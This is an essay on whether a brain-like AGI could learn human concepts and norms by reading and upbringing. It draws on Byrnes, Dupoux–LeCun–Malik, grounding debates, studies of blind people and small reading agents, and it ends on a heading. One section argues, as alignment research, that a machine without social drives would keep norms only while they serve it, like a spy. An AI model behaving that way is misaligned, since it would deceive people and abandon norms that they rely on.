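# Could a brain-like AGI acquire human concepts and norms by reading and upbringing?

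## What is a brain-like AGI, and how does its learning differ from a language model's?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do nearly everything a capable person can, including long, open-ended work such as founding a company or developing a new science. Many people who expect AGI think it will be a much-improved version of the language models behind today's chatbots, which learn chiefly by predicting text that people have written. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, instead expects a machine that learns and plans the way a human brain does, which he calls "brain-like AGI".

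A language model picks up human concepts, and human habits of acting on them, from its training text, and researchers often count this as a safety advantage. A brain-like AGI would start without that advantage, but it could read and talk with people, and someone could raise it with some care, as parents raise children. Whether reading and upbringing could give it what a language model gets from training text depends on how each system learns.

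*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) defines a brain-like AGI as one that can do what humans have done, such as inventing language, science and technology with nobody to show them how, by using the same algorithmic tricks that make this possible in the brain. It would learn and plan the way people do, but it could have goals no human has ever had. Byrnes does not mean a copy of somebody's brain running on a computer (whole brain emulation), a network whose units fire in pulses as neurons do (a spiking network), or a program that breeds better programs by evolutionary search.

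Byrnes classifies brain-like AGI as "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, shifting towards actions that earn a higher score, called the reward. "Model-based" means that the program also learns to predict what its actions will lead to, and uses those predictions to plan. The "actor" proposes actions and the "critic" estimates how good they are. Byrnes thinks that, for safety purposes, a brain-like AGI would have more in common with MuZero than with a language model, though it would not be quite like either. MuZero is a DeepMind program that mastered Go and video games using a learned model of the game.

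### One turn of the cycle

Byrnes describes the brain as repeating a cycle while the animal is awake. A brain-like AGI would run some version of this cycle.

A woman walking to the gym along a street she hardly knows smells baking and sees a café. Her brain constantly predicts what she will see and smell next, but it did not predict this. The error changes her world-model, the learned part of the system that predicts what it will observe and what its actions would lead to, and she now expects a café there. This updating needs no reward, so she would learn where the café was even if she hated cake.

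Next she considers a plan, which is to go in and have a slice. Byrnes uses the broader term "thought". Her world-model predicts what would follow, including the sweetness, the queue and the missed half hour of exercise. Other learned circuits then give the thought a valence, an overall judgement of how good or bad it is. If the valence is high, the thought persists, calls up further thoughts that serve it, such as whether she has brought her purse, and sends commands to her legs. If it is low, the brain drops the thought and tries another, perhaps the gym again. On this account, the brain decides largely by trying one thought after another and keeping whichever has the higher valence.

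She goes in and eats the cake. Circuits she was born with register sugar reaching a hungry body, and this reward trains the systems that led her there. The valence circuits update their estimate, so thoughts of that café get a slightly higher valence next time, and the part that generates thoughts becomes more likely to produce similar plans. If the cake had made her sick, both changes would have gone the other way.

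The reward function is fixed code (in an animal, innate circuitry) that scores what is happening, whereas valence is learned and can attach to anything the agent can think about, including cafés it has never visited and events years away. On Byrnes's account, the innate circuitry usually leaves the learned valence unchanged but sometimes overrides it. For example, an animal may have learned to dread a cue that precedes a horribly salty taste. If it is then deprived of salt, the innate circuitry, which detects both the shortage and the coming salt, can turn the dread into attraction before the animal has had any chance to relearn.

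Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the textbook version of the problem in one line. The agent looks for the policy π, its rule for choosing actions, that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is the action the agent takes, and r is the reward function. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Brains fit the formula only loosely, since Byrnes holds that their rewards can depend on what the animal is thinking as well as on what it does. Even so, in brains as in the formula, the world supplies the states and the agent learns the policy, but neither supplies r.

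### Where the reward comes from

In people, r comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain. Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, divides the brain into regions that do something useful from the start and regions that emit noise until they learn. He argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume belongs to the second group. This group includes the cortex, which builds the world-model, and the striatum, which learns to estimate valence. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the rest. They run circuits that the genome specifies, such as those for goosebumps and vomiting, and send rewards to the regions that learn.

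Byrnes uses the term "innate drives" for the components of the reward function, such as hunger, pain and the social instincts. These drives explain how a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex end up so different even though they run roughly similar learning algorithms. In his deliberately crude example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn and the person's rewards high social status.

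The innate part has no direct access to what the learned part has learned. For example, mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, since it is often a bird. The genome cannot tie that reaction to particular neurons in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from experience and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent the shape. So the brainstem has its own visual system, which is cruder but ready at birth. The problem is worse for concepts such as debt, popularity, school grades and soy sauce, which exist only as patterns in the learned part. The innate circuits cannot reward any of them without some indirect mechanism.

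*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a reward function "slot" in a brain-like AGI's source code, which developers can fill with whatever they like. Some drives are probably necessary, because without curiosity, at least early on, and perhaps an innate attraction to human speech and activity, the system might never learn enough to count as intelligent. Social instincts seem optional for this purpose, since some people seem to lack several of them and still understand the world well. Drives that developers invent, such as one to raise a company's bank balance, also seem optional. Byrnes points out that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever, so leaving the slot empty would not produce a neutral, reasonable machine.

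Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes, who thinks it does, counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly on his side and most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, against him. Dupoux and colleagues also disagree with him, writing that no animal begins with a randomly initialised network and that evolution supplies a structured nervous system and a timetable for its growth. But both sides cite Morton and Johnson's 1991 work on newborns' attention to faces, and both conclude that something innate steers infants towards other people. Their disagreement is the narrower one of how much else is innate. This could matter a good deal for a machine that is supposed to learn as children do. If Byrnes is wrong, some of a child's quickness with human concepts may come from inherited wiring in the cortex,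 which a designer who supplied only a learning algorithm and a reward function would have left out.

### How a prediction becomes an utterance

Language models begin with pretraining. Developers take an enormous body of text, cut it into words and pieces of words, and show it to a network a stretch at a time. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program looks at which piece actually came next and nudges the network's internal numbers so that it would have given that piece a higher probability. Over the whole body of text, training minimises

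L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the piece at position t and p is the probability the network gave it after seeing everything before. The formula contains no reward and no action. It measures only how badly the network predicted.

The network writes by predicting the next piece of text, picking a piece according to the predicted probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Using a prediction of human behaviour as one's own output is called imitative learning. Byrnes finds it so odd that in *Foom & Doom 2* he renames it "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

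Nothing in a brain does this, he argues. When a child hears someone speak, her cortex predicts upcoming sounds. When she speaks, it sends commands to her tongue and larynx, and she has to work out which commands make which sounds. Roboticists face the same problem. Dupoux and colleagues explain that a robot watching a person pour tea sees images, but it needs motor commands for its own, differently built body. Engineers often avoid this problem by having people operate the robot remotely, so that the recording already contains the commands. Infants have no such help, and often they don't start by copying. They roll and crawl before they walk, though nobody around them moves that way, and their early babbling, which even children with hearing loss produce, does not resemble the speech around them.

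The bodily gap cannot be the whole explanation, because a brain-like AGI that only read and typed text would still not copy by default, even though its observations and actions would both be characters. In the cycle described above, a predicted character changes the world-model, while typing a character is an action, which happens because the thought of typing it had a good enough valence. People imitate one another constantly, but Byrnes says they do so because they want to, whether or not they notice it. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A language model fresh from pretraining has no such preference about whom to copy and just continues the text.

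Byrnes once considered what would happen if someone tried to raise a pure predictor in a family. In his example, a network trains on footage from a video camera in a loving home, with the sole aim of predicting what comes next. Pressing a button plays its best prediction aloud. When the mother turns to it, says "How are" and presses the button, it says "you doing, my sweet child?" The network continues the mother's part of the conversation because that is what it predicts will come next.

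The pure predictor makes the same mistake with hunger. It will say "I'm hungry" when other people would be hungry and say so, but never because it is hungry itself. Even if engineers wire in an internal signal that means "I am hungry", training will teach the network to ignore it because it doesn't help predict the video. A child, by contrast, says "I'm hungry" to get fed. Byrnes believes that a child who had only ever met its mother would still learn to take its own part in a conversation, without having seen two other people talk. This is a guess, and testing it would be unethical, but a pure predictor in the child's position would have no examples to learn the skill from.

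Chatbots answer questions instead of continuing them because developers train them further on conversations with each speaker's turn labelled, which makes a reply the most likely continuation of a question. In the discussion where Byrnes set out the household example, his opponent proposed a similar approach for a machine childhood, with separate sections in the model's text for what it observes and what it does. Byrnes replied that the plan relied on models already trained on internet text. The human-like conduct would then come mostly from imitating millions of people, and little of it from the childhood.

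### What human text supplies

Pretraining on text teaches a language model about human concepts and norms, such as what a promise is, what counts as rude, and why people queue. It also teaches the model to behave in ways that mostly follow those norms, because most of the people who wrote the text were following them, or at least writing as though they were. The model learns both together, since learning to predict a polite reply also gives it the means to produce one.

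A brain-like AGI would learn knowledge and behaviour separately. Whatever it read or heard would go into its world-model and improve its predictions about people, while its actions would depend on valence, which its rewards had trained. Could reading and upbringing give it the knowledge, the behaviour, or both? Understanding a norm well may bring some inclination to keep it, or that inclination may need a separate source. The language model's head start may also be smaller than it looks, depending on how much of its present ability still comes from pretraining.

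### Whether anyone will build one

No brain-like AGI exists. Today's strongest AI systems are language models trained further with reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree over whether a different kind of system will replace them.

Byrnes does not think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, which is a minority view among people who worry about AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimated that probably more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance think they are on one. He argues from the brain as an existence proof. Its design fits into a rather small genome and can have changed little since our ancestors split from chimpanzees, yet it enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets, which evolution on the savannah never selected for. He concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm must exist, and people are looking for it. He expects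 superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he is unsure and allows that it could come sooner or later.

The existence proof shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that language models will fall short of the same abilities. Byrnes believes they will, but expressly declines to defend that belief in the essay. He has since conceded, in a February 2026 podcast published as *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that if pressed for a guess earlier he would have underestimated language models. He also gave up the word "plateau", because it implies that they will stop improving in every respect, but he still predicted that in some respects they will never match a human brain. He still expected them to struggle more the further they went from anything in their training data. That claim has become harder to defend, because systems built on language models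 have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. His other main reason for expecting language models to fall short is continual learning, meaning learning that continues after deployment and can overwrite earlier learning.

The argument about continual learning is unsettled. A reader of the interview pointed out that human knowledge also builds up as each generation teaches the next, and suggested that a million copies of one model could pool a week's experience into the training data for its successor. Byrnes answered that the model would make mistakes, lock them in by training on them, and reason from them to worse ones. Another reader replied that Byrnes was describing a model that trains on its own unchecked output, and that copies that ran experiments and consulted people might catch the errors. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to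 continual learn*, Byrnes allows that some add-on might give language models continual learning, and argues only that imitation would not provide it.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues against people who say that AGI needs a new kind of system and conclude that it must be far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has gone on for *a* years can expect to go on for about *a* more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is a/(a + t), so the chance that the wait ends within a/3 years is 25%. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was nine years old when he wrote, so an advance of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which he counts as sixteen years old, there is a 25% chance within about five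 years. A rule of thumb applied to two dates is weak evidence, but it is enough to cast doubt on the idea that "new paradigm" means "not for decades". Alexander also expects the leading laboratories not to pursue new paradigms while bigger language models keep improving, which would delay the switch.

The shift from language models to brain-like AGI may not be clean. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that nearly every approach to AI lets developers mix imitation with reinforcement learning, and that a new approach might be combined with language models. Byrnes doubts that the mixture would help. He suggests that making Alice blurt out whatever Bob would say in her place would get in the way of her own thinking. But developers mix methods whenever it helps, and a hybrid would keep some of what a language model learns from text. The question of what reading and upbringing can teach is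 clearest for a system that does no imitative learning at all.

Some well-known researchers are already trying to build learners that are not language models. Yann LeCun left his job as chief AI scientist at Meta to build systems around world-models at a start-up called AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he called large language models a dead end. He described his plans for the company in an October interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

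In a March 2026 paper, LeCun, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik give the fullest sketch of what a lifelong learner might look like. They complain that deployed AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" and that human engineers do the learning for them, by collecting new data and training a new model. In their design, System A learns by observing and System B learns by acting. System M selects which of them should be learning at each moment, from what data and towards what target. It responds to signals such as surprise and uncertainty, and to built-in ones such as pain or another creature's direct gaze. The three researchers call the design a conceptual sketch that needs a great deal more work.

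Much of this resembles Byrnes's picture, with System M doing part of the job he gives to the hypothalamus and brainstem. But Byrnes imagines a randomly initialised learner with a reward function that somebody writes, whereas Dupoux and colleagues propose two nested rounds of optimisation. The outer round, standing in for evolution, tunes System M and the starting state of the other two systems, and the inner round runs through each learner's lifetime. Because System M can generate internal rewards, some of what such a machine found rewarding would come from the outer search rather than from a programmer.

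## Could it learn human concepts and norms by reading?

A brain-like AGI's world-model learns from prediction errors, and text supplies those as readily as everyday experience does. Suppose the AGI reads a novel in which a man promises to repay his sister, spends the money on a horse, and then runs into her at a wedding. If its world-model has learned only which words tend to follow which, it will predict the next page badly. It will do better with an internal variable for a promise still owed, which switches on when a character gives his word, switches off when he keeps it, and in between leads the model to expect reproaches and evasions. Nobody has to define "promise" for the AGI or reward it for learning the concept. The world-model keeps the variable because it reduces prediction errors, both in this novel and in many other texts, such as contracts and letters of complaint.

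Language models acquire concepts in much the same way. But a brain-like AGI with a camera could also use words to predict things that are not words. Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, built a small agent called Dynalang that does this. At each step it takes in one video frame and one word or piece of a word, and a single world-model predicts what comes next in both. If someone mentions that the book is in the bedroom and the agent later sees it there, the world-model learns the connection, even if no reward depends on it. Lin and colleagues chose this design because most remarks do not tell the listener what to do. "I put the bowls away" predicts that the bowls will be in the cupboard, but the right response depends on the task. A robot that is tidying up should move on to its next chore, while one that is serving dinner should go to the cupboard.

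Before it can learn from reading, the machine needs a learning algorithm that can carry information across many pages. It also needs a drive that keeps it looking at text, such as curiosity, which Byrnes thinks is probably necessary. Finally, it needs enough earlier exposure for the words to be partly predictable, because a page of print is close to noise for an untrained world-model.

That last requirement was a problem for Lin and colleagues' agent, which struggled when it had to learn its vocabulary from scratch while also learning a game with a difficult manual. The researchers then trained the world-model on text alone, with no pictures, actions or rewards, before the agent learned the game. Reading manuals from the same game closed much of the gap with a version that used word representations from T5, an existing language model. After reading two million short stories written by GPT-4,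 which were not about the game, the agent outperformed the T5 version.

The world-model also learned a little about people from the stories, though not reliably. Lin and colleagues gave it the opening of a story about Tom, who has lost his special belt, and had it continue from when his mother sees him. In one continuation she asks Tom why he is sad. In another she is "frustrated and asked him what was rude". The first continuation suggests that the model had begun to learn the norm of asking a sad child what is wrong.

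### The dictionary and the octopus

An old objection holds that no amount of reading would produce understanding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and argued that at least some symbols have to connect to things a creature can perceive and sort for itself. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* describes language models trained only on text as close to the standard case of this problem, since they define each symbol by the other symbols that occur around it. Trott adds that if human comprehension requires simulating bodily experience, one could deny without any testing that such models understand language. Whether comprehension does require this is disputed.

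The best-known modern version of the objection is a 2020 thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and starts answering in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing. Then a bear attacks the person at the other end, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

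The example has turned out to be a poor forecast about machines. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they have read about both, whereas the octopus had read only two people's conversations. Bender and Koller could reply that giving good advice is not the same as understanding meaning. But for a machine that has to operate among people, it matters first whether it predicts them correctly, which researchers can test.

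*Aligning sensations* (2026) revisits a test case that John Locke proposed in 1690. After reading a great deal and questioning his friends, a blind man announced that he understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought words could never bring him any closer to understanding the color.

People born blind know a good deal more than that. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. For half the objects, such as fairy-tale books and fruit candies, having many colours serves a purpose. For the other half, such as instruction manuals and mild painkillers, it is useless or distracting. A typical sighted person's answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the averages from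 a separate sighted group, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking, and a typical blind person's had a correlation of 0.59. Both groups gave more colours to the objects for which many colours are useful, by about the same margin. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children, and that colours grab a child's attention.

Colour has no counterpart in sound or touch, so this knowledge must have come mainly through language. The blind participants had evidently done more than memorise it, since they could work out an answer from what an object was for. Blind people do worse on arbitrary facts. Hauptman and colleagues cite earlier work in which only half the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, whereas every sighted participant did. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a similar gap for size. Blind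 and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. Blind people do share some arbitrary-looking associations with sighted people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

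Norms may divide in a similar way. A reader can work out why nobody should interrupt a surgeon, but can learn how many kisses people exchange in greeting in a particular French town only by happening to read about it. A machine's memory ought to help with the second kind of norm. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4, which was trained on text, gives brown as the color of aardvarks and pink as the color of axolotls.

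Blind people are not quite Locke's test of words alone, because they also have bodies, four other senses and whatever equipment humans are born with for understanding other people. Language models come closer to that test. When Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a text-only version of GPT-4, its answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Like them, it gave more colours to objects for which colours are useful, but a few of its answers were distinctly odd, including one about scrapbooking tape. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh and colleagues, 2024) reports broader agreement with people, and also reports that GPT-4's names for colours shifted between English and Russian roughly as people's do.

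How well text conveys a concept depends on the kind of concept. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The models came closest to people on features such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. They did worse on features tied to the senses, and worst on those tied to moving one's body. The study did not test moral concepts as such, but words like "betrayal" and "fairness" surely depend more on feelings and relationships than on using the hands, so text should convey them comparatively well.

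This matters because shame would probably be to a machine without social instincts what colour is to blind people. The machine could see red with a camera, but it might never feel shame, so it would have to learn what brings shame on, what it is for and what people do about it. Writers have been describing all three for a few thousand years. The word ratings, however, only test tasks like rating "shame" as unpleasant, which is much easier than predicting what an ashamed man will do next week.

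### Agents that read the manual

Language models show what text contains, but they are the wrong kind of system for testing whether a reinforcement learner can use it. The systems most similar to a brain-like AGI that reads are small game-playing agents like Dynalang, which learn a world-model and then train an actor and a critic inside it.

Lin and colleagues first tried Dynalang in a simulated house with 38 chores, such as putting a bottle in the recycling bin. As well as instructions, the agent received hints about where things were or how a particular bin opened, and sometimes the correction "no, turn around". Nobody told it what the hints meant. For comparison, Lin and colleagues trained two standard agents without a world-model, IMPALA and R2D2. IMPALA hardly learned the chores. When the language was more varied, R2D2's score fell, whereas Dynalang's rose. This supports Lin and colleagues'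 idea that learning what a remark predicts is easier than learning directly what to do about it.

A harder test, called Messenger, comes closer to learning from a book. The agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid with symbols for things such as a plane, a ferry and a researcher. One carries a message, one should receive it, and one is an enemy. The roles change from game to game, and the agent can learn them only from the manual, which contains sentences such as "The ferry chasing you is an enemy". So the agent has to work out which symbol is the ferry, partly by watching how things move, and then act on its role.

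Dynalang learned to play even the hardest stage, where the other agents that Lin and colleagues tried made no progress, but that result came from games it had trained on. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, retrained Dynalang with its published code and found that it won almost none of the games it had not seen. They also built an agent, LED-WM, whose world-model has an extra mechanism for matching each symbol on the grid to the sentence about it. The table gives both agents' win rates on unseen games, alongside published results for EMMA and CRL, two agents that use the manual to choose actions without a world-model.

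| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynalang | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |
| EMMA, trained on easier stages first | 88% | 95% | 22% |
| CRL | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 52% | 35% |

LED-WM probably did poorly at stage 2 because every training game at that stage had one thing that chased the agent, one that fled and one that stood still, while the test games used other combinations. When Nguyen and Lee tested LED-WM on new games that kept the familiar combination, it won 97% of them. They suspect that it had learned false regularities, such as "a dog is always a goal", which CRL has a special mechanism to prevent. A machine that read about promises only in fairy tales might make a similar mistake, and the obvious remedy is wider reading.

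LED-WM could also practise a new game before playing it. Given the manual and the opening position, its world-model simulated 60 games, and the agent practised on simulated games if the predicted score was low. At the hardest stage, this raised the average score from −0.11 to −0.01, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs and too small to rely on. But the procedure is a simple form of what a brain-like AGI would do with a book on etiquette, if it had a reason to.

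These agents are tiny by current standards, and Messenger's manuals use only 1,125 different words. LED-WM also processes each sentence through T5, so another model does part of the reading. Talking was harder for them than reading. In a simulated room where it had to answer questions about the colours of objects, Dynalang learned to answer with a vocabulary of 15 words but failed with 10,000. Its performance recovered when Lin and colleagues biased its choice of words towards those its world-model predicted it would hear next. This is a form of imitative learning, which Byrnes says brains don't use.

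Some newer projects start from a language model instead of teaching a world-model to read. *LaLa-World* (2026) builds its predictor on one and uses words to describe both a robot's movements and changes in a scene, so it can learn from simulations, robot recordings, pictures and video together. On average, it planned better than earlier world-models of its type that researchers had trained separately for each task. If designers of a brain-like AGI took this shortcut, its world-model would begin with most of what a language model has learned about people. The AGI could still decide what to do by valence, as Byrnes describes.

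### A child's ration of words

Children learn from far less language than language models do. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) uses an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 36 to 126 million by the age of eighteen. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a 2023 competition, impressive language models need hundreds of times more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. The gap has since grown much wider. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word pieces, roughly a hundred thousand childhoods' worth.

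A brain-like AGI could read everything a language model reads, but it would not need to if it learned as efficiently as people do. The amount of text it needs matters more if its designers want to give it a real upbringing, with books they have chosen and conversations they have planned. A hundred million words is about a thousand novels, which people could select with some care, but nobody could vet 15 trillion.

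The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests what language models can learn from so little text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 100 million words for the main track and 10 million for a smaller one. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that entrants may go through the text up to ten times and use as much computing power as they like. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller and Ross, 2024) reports 31 entries in the second round. A hybrid that learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks did best, and entries that used more computation tended to score higher. In the track that combined pictures with text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. A child's advantage may well lie in combining words with sight, which the entrants had not found out how to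 reproduce.

Those results are only loosely relevant to norms. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which cover grammar, keeping track of objects, basic knowledge of the world, and how closely a model's reading times and vocabulary growth match people's. None of them mainly tests manners or morals, so a model could do well on them without knowing that it is rude to read over a stranger's shoulder.

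The best-known study of learning from a child's own experience has the same limit. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with what people said to him. The network learned to match words with what was in view. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is striking for roughly 1% of one toddler's waking hours, and it counts against the view that a learner needs specialised innate machinery to connect words with things. But the words were mostly nouns like "ball" and "crib", and a network can't learn "promise" by matching it to a picture of one. Michael Frank at Stanford has since been collecting recordings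 from more babies, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik would like to use such footage to study how babies experiment, by looking at what a baby did and what happened just before and after.

### What nobody writes down

A machine that learns from text learns what people bother to mention, however much it reads. Bananas are usually yellow, but people have more reason to mention the colour of a green one. Hauptman and colleagues, citing *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), say that this bias seems to mislead smaller language models but not blind people. The largest models mostly get such colours right.

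Norms are more likely to be written down than obvious facts about bananas, because people tell stories about broken norms. Hardly anyone writes that guests should not open the bedside drawers, but a host might write to an advice column after a guest does. Comic novels, disciplinary hearings, guides for immigrants and books on bringing up toddlers also spell out rules that most adults follow without thinking. It is hard to estimate how many norms remain unwritten, because listing them means writing them down.

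Reading would probably still leave some gaps. Text conveys amounts poorly, such as how close to stand, how long to hold someone's gaze, or how many times to offer help before it becomes a nuisance. It also contains little about the customs of a particular family or office, or about people who seldom write. When an official rule differs from actual practice, as with working hours at many firms, people tend to publish the official rule.

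Video would help with the amounts because it shows distances and pauses. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that adding general video improved a model's predictions of what a camera would see as it moved around, although nobody tested that model on manners. However, much video shows people performing, and Dupoux and colleagues point out that systems that only observe struggle to tell correlation from causation. A machine might see that people lower their voices near a hospital bed and not know whether the reason was the bed, the patient or the nurse. In conversation, it could ask. It could also make small mistakes and have someone correct them, which is how newcomers usually learn an office's customs.

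Current AI systems are not especially good at learning rules by trial and error. *Gym-V* (2026) trained agents on visual games with and without the rules in the prompt. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game in which one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, the agents improved steadily with the rules and barely at all without them. In Minesweeper, they improved more without the rules, perhaps because every move gives immediate feedback. Social life seems closer to Sokoban, because people often say nothing when someone offends them, and some offences are hard to undo.

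*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses games with unconventional rules that players must discover for themselves. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. The best human players still beat the best language-model agent. Agents sometimes find a rule but fail to use it. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests but did not plan ahead, and a later guest had nowhere safe to sleep.

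Gopnik might not be surprised by this. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she says that young children handle unusual outcomes better than scientists do, because someone with strong expectations rightly needs more evidence to give them up. A system that has learned from a lot of text has very strong expectations about hard work and promotion. Gopnik regards large AI models as a cultural technology, like writing and libraries. They pass on what people have already found out, and in her view finding out something new takes experiment. She has a video of this, in which her two-year-old son, given a spoon and a whole avocado, bangs the spoon on the side, turns the avocado over and tries many other things, few of which get any of it into his mouth.

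Gopnik's argument is strong for avocados but weaker for norms. A book about avocados describes something that would be the same if nobody had written the book. But a norm consists largely of what people do, expect and object to, and people do a lot of their objecting in writing. Gopnik seems to see a difference here too. When her interviewer, Tyler Cowen, offered a four-year-old learning to use a fork properly as an example of a child weighing evidence, she first responded that using a fork properly is a matter of conforming to a norm.

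Ignorance of human norms therefore looks like a minor obstacle for a brain-like AGI. Language models have already learned most common norms from text, and a machine that could invent a science on its own should be able to learn how an office works. The main uncertainty is whether people understand one another partly by consulting their own feelings. If they do, a machine without those feelings would have to learn the same things from what people say and do. Evidence from blind people suggests that it could learn much of this knowledge that way but would get some details wrong. A new machine would probably make most of its mistakes over the unspoken customs of a particular place, and it would make fewer if it knew to ask about them.

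## Would knowing human norms make it want to follow them?

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that learning to predict people well, from novels, advice columns and disciplinary hearings, would not make a machine want to behave as they do. His example is a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. Anyone watching learns something about what Ahmed wants and believes, and also learns that he gets an ice cream after a few minutes and nobody minds. A watcher who likes ice cream now knows how to get some, but one who doesn't has no reason to join the queue.

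Most people who see Ahmed also react to him. They feel sorry for him because he looks sad, or they decide that only losers buy ice cream at that window, and either feeling may change what they do next. Byrnes attributes these reactions to social instincts. Because nearly everyone has these instincts, a mind without them seems like a strange malfunction, but he thinks designers will get one unless they build the instincts in. Such a mind would treat Ahmed as more data. Watching him would no more make it want to copy him than watching water go over a waterfall makes people want to jump off the cliff. Understanding his feelings wouldn't change this, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking.

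The argument runs as follows:

1. Watching, reading and listening change an agent's world-model.
2. What the agent does depends on valence.
3. Valence comes, in the end, from the reward function.
4. An agent with no social drives gets no reward from pleasing people or from doing as they do.
5. So learning a norm gives this agent no inclination to keep it, unless keeping it leads to something else that the agent finds rewarding.

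This conclusion is consistent with a lot of good behaviour. A machine that needed people's help would queue and say thank you, much as a spy abroad follows local customs, but it would stop when the customs were no longer useful to it.

The first two premises describe how a brain-like AGI works, and the fourth specifies the kind of agent. The third is the easiest to doubt, because valence can attach to things that have never brought a reward, such as cake from a café one has never visited. If valence can spread from an agent's own pleasures to other people's, or to whatever people call "good", the agent might come to care about norms that its designers never rewarded.

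### Hume and the amoralist

Byrnes's argument goes back to David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Believing that the ice is thin keeps a skater off the pond only because she wants to stay dry. Byrnes adds an account of where such desires come from. Hume separately argued that facts alone never logically entail what anyone ought to do, which is usually called the is–ought gap. Byrnes borrows the words "is" and "ought", but his claim is about what makes an agent act, so a machine that correctly deduced that it ought to keep a promise could still break it.

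The opposing view, motivational internalism, holds that moral judgement itself motivates. On this view, anyone who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong is at least slightly disinclined to steal. Some internalists agree with Kant that reason alone can supply this motivation. If they are right, a machine clever enough to reach sound moral judgements would have some motivation to act on them.

The standard counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, who agrees that stealing is wrong but doesn't care. Internalists often answer that the amoralist isn't making a moral judgement and means only that other people call stealing wrong. This may be an adequate defence of internalism, but it doesn't help a designer. A well-read machine would certainly know what people call wrong, but internalism doesn't explain how it would come to make moral judgements of its own.

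Hume seems to have thought that moral judgement also depends on sharing other people's feelings. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Against Empathy*, denies this and argues that it depends on other emotions, such as anger and disgust. *Not By Empathy Alone*, a set of extracts from another of his papers, includes his view that emotions are essential to moral judgement and moral motivation. If Prinz is right, a machine could be moral without empathy, but it would need something that served the same function as indignation or guilt.

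### People who know the rules

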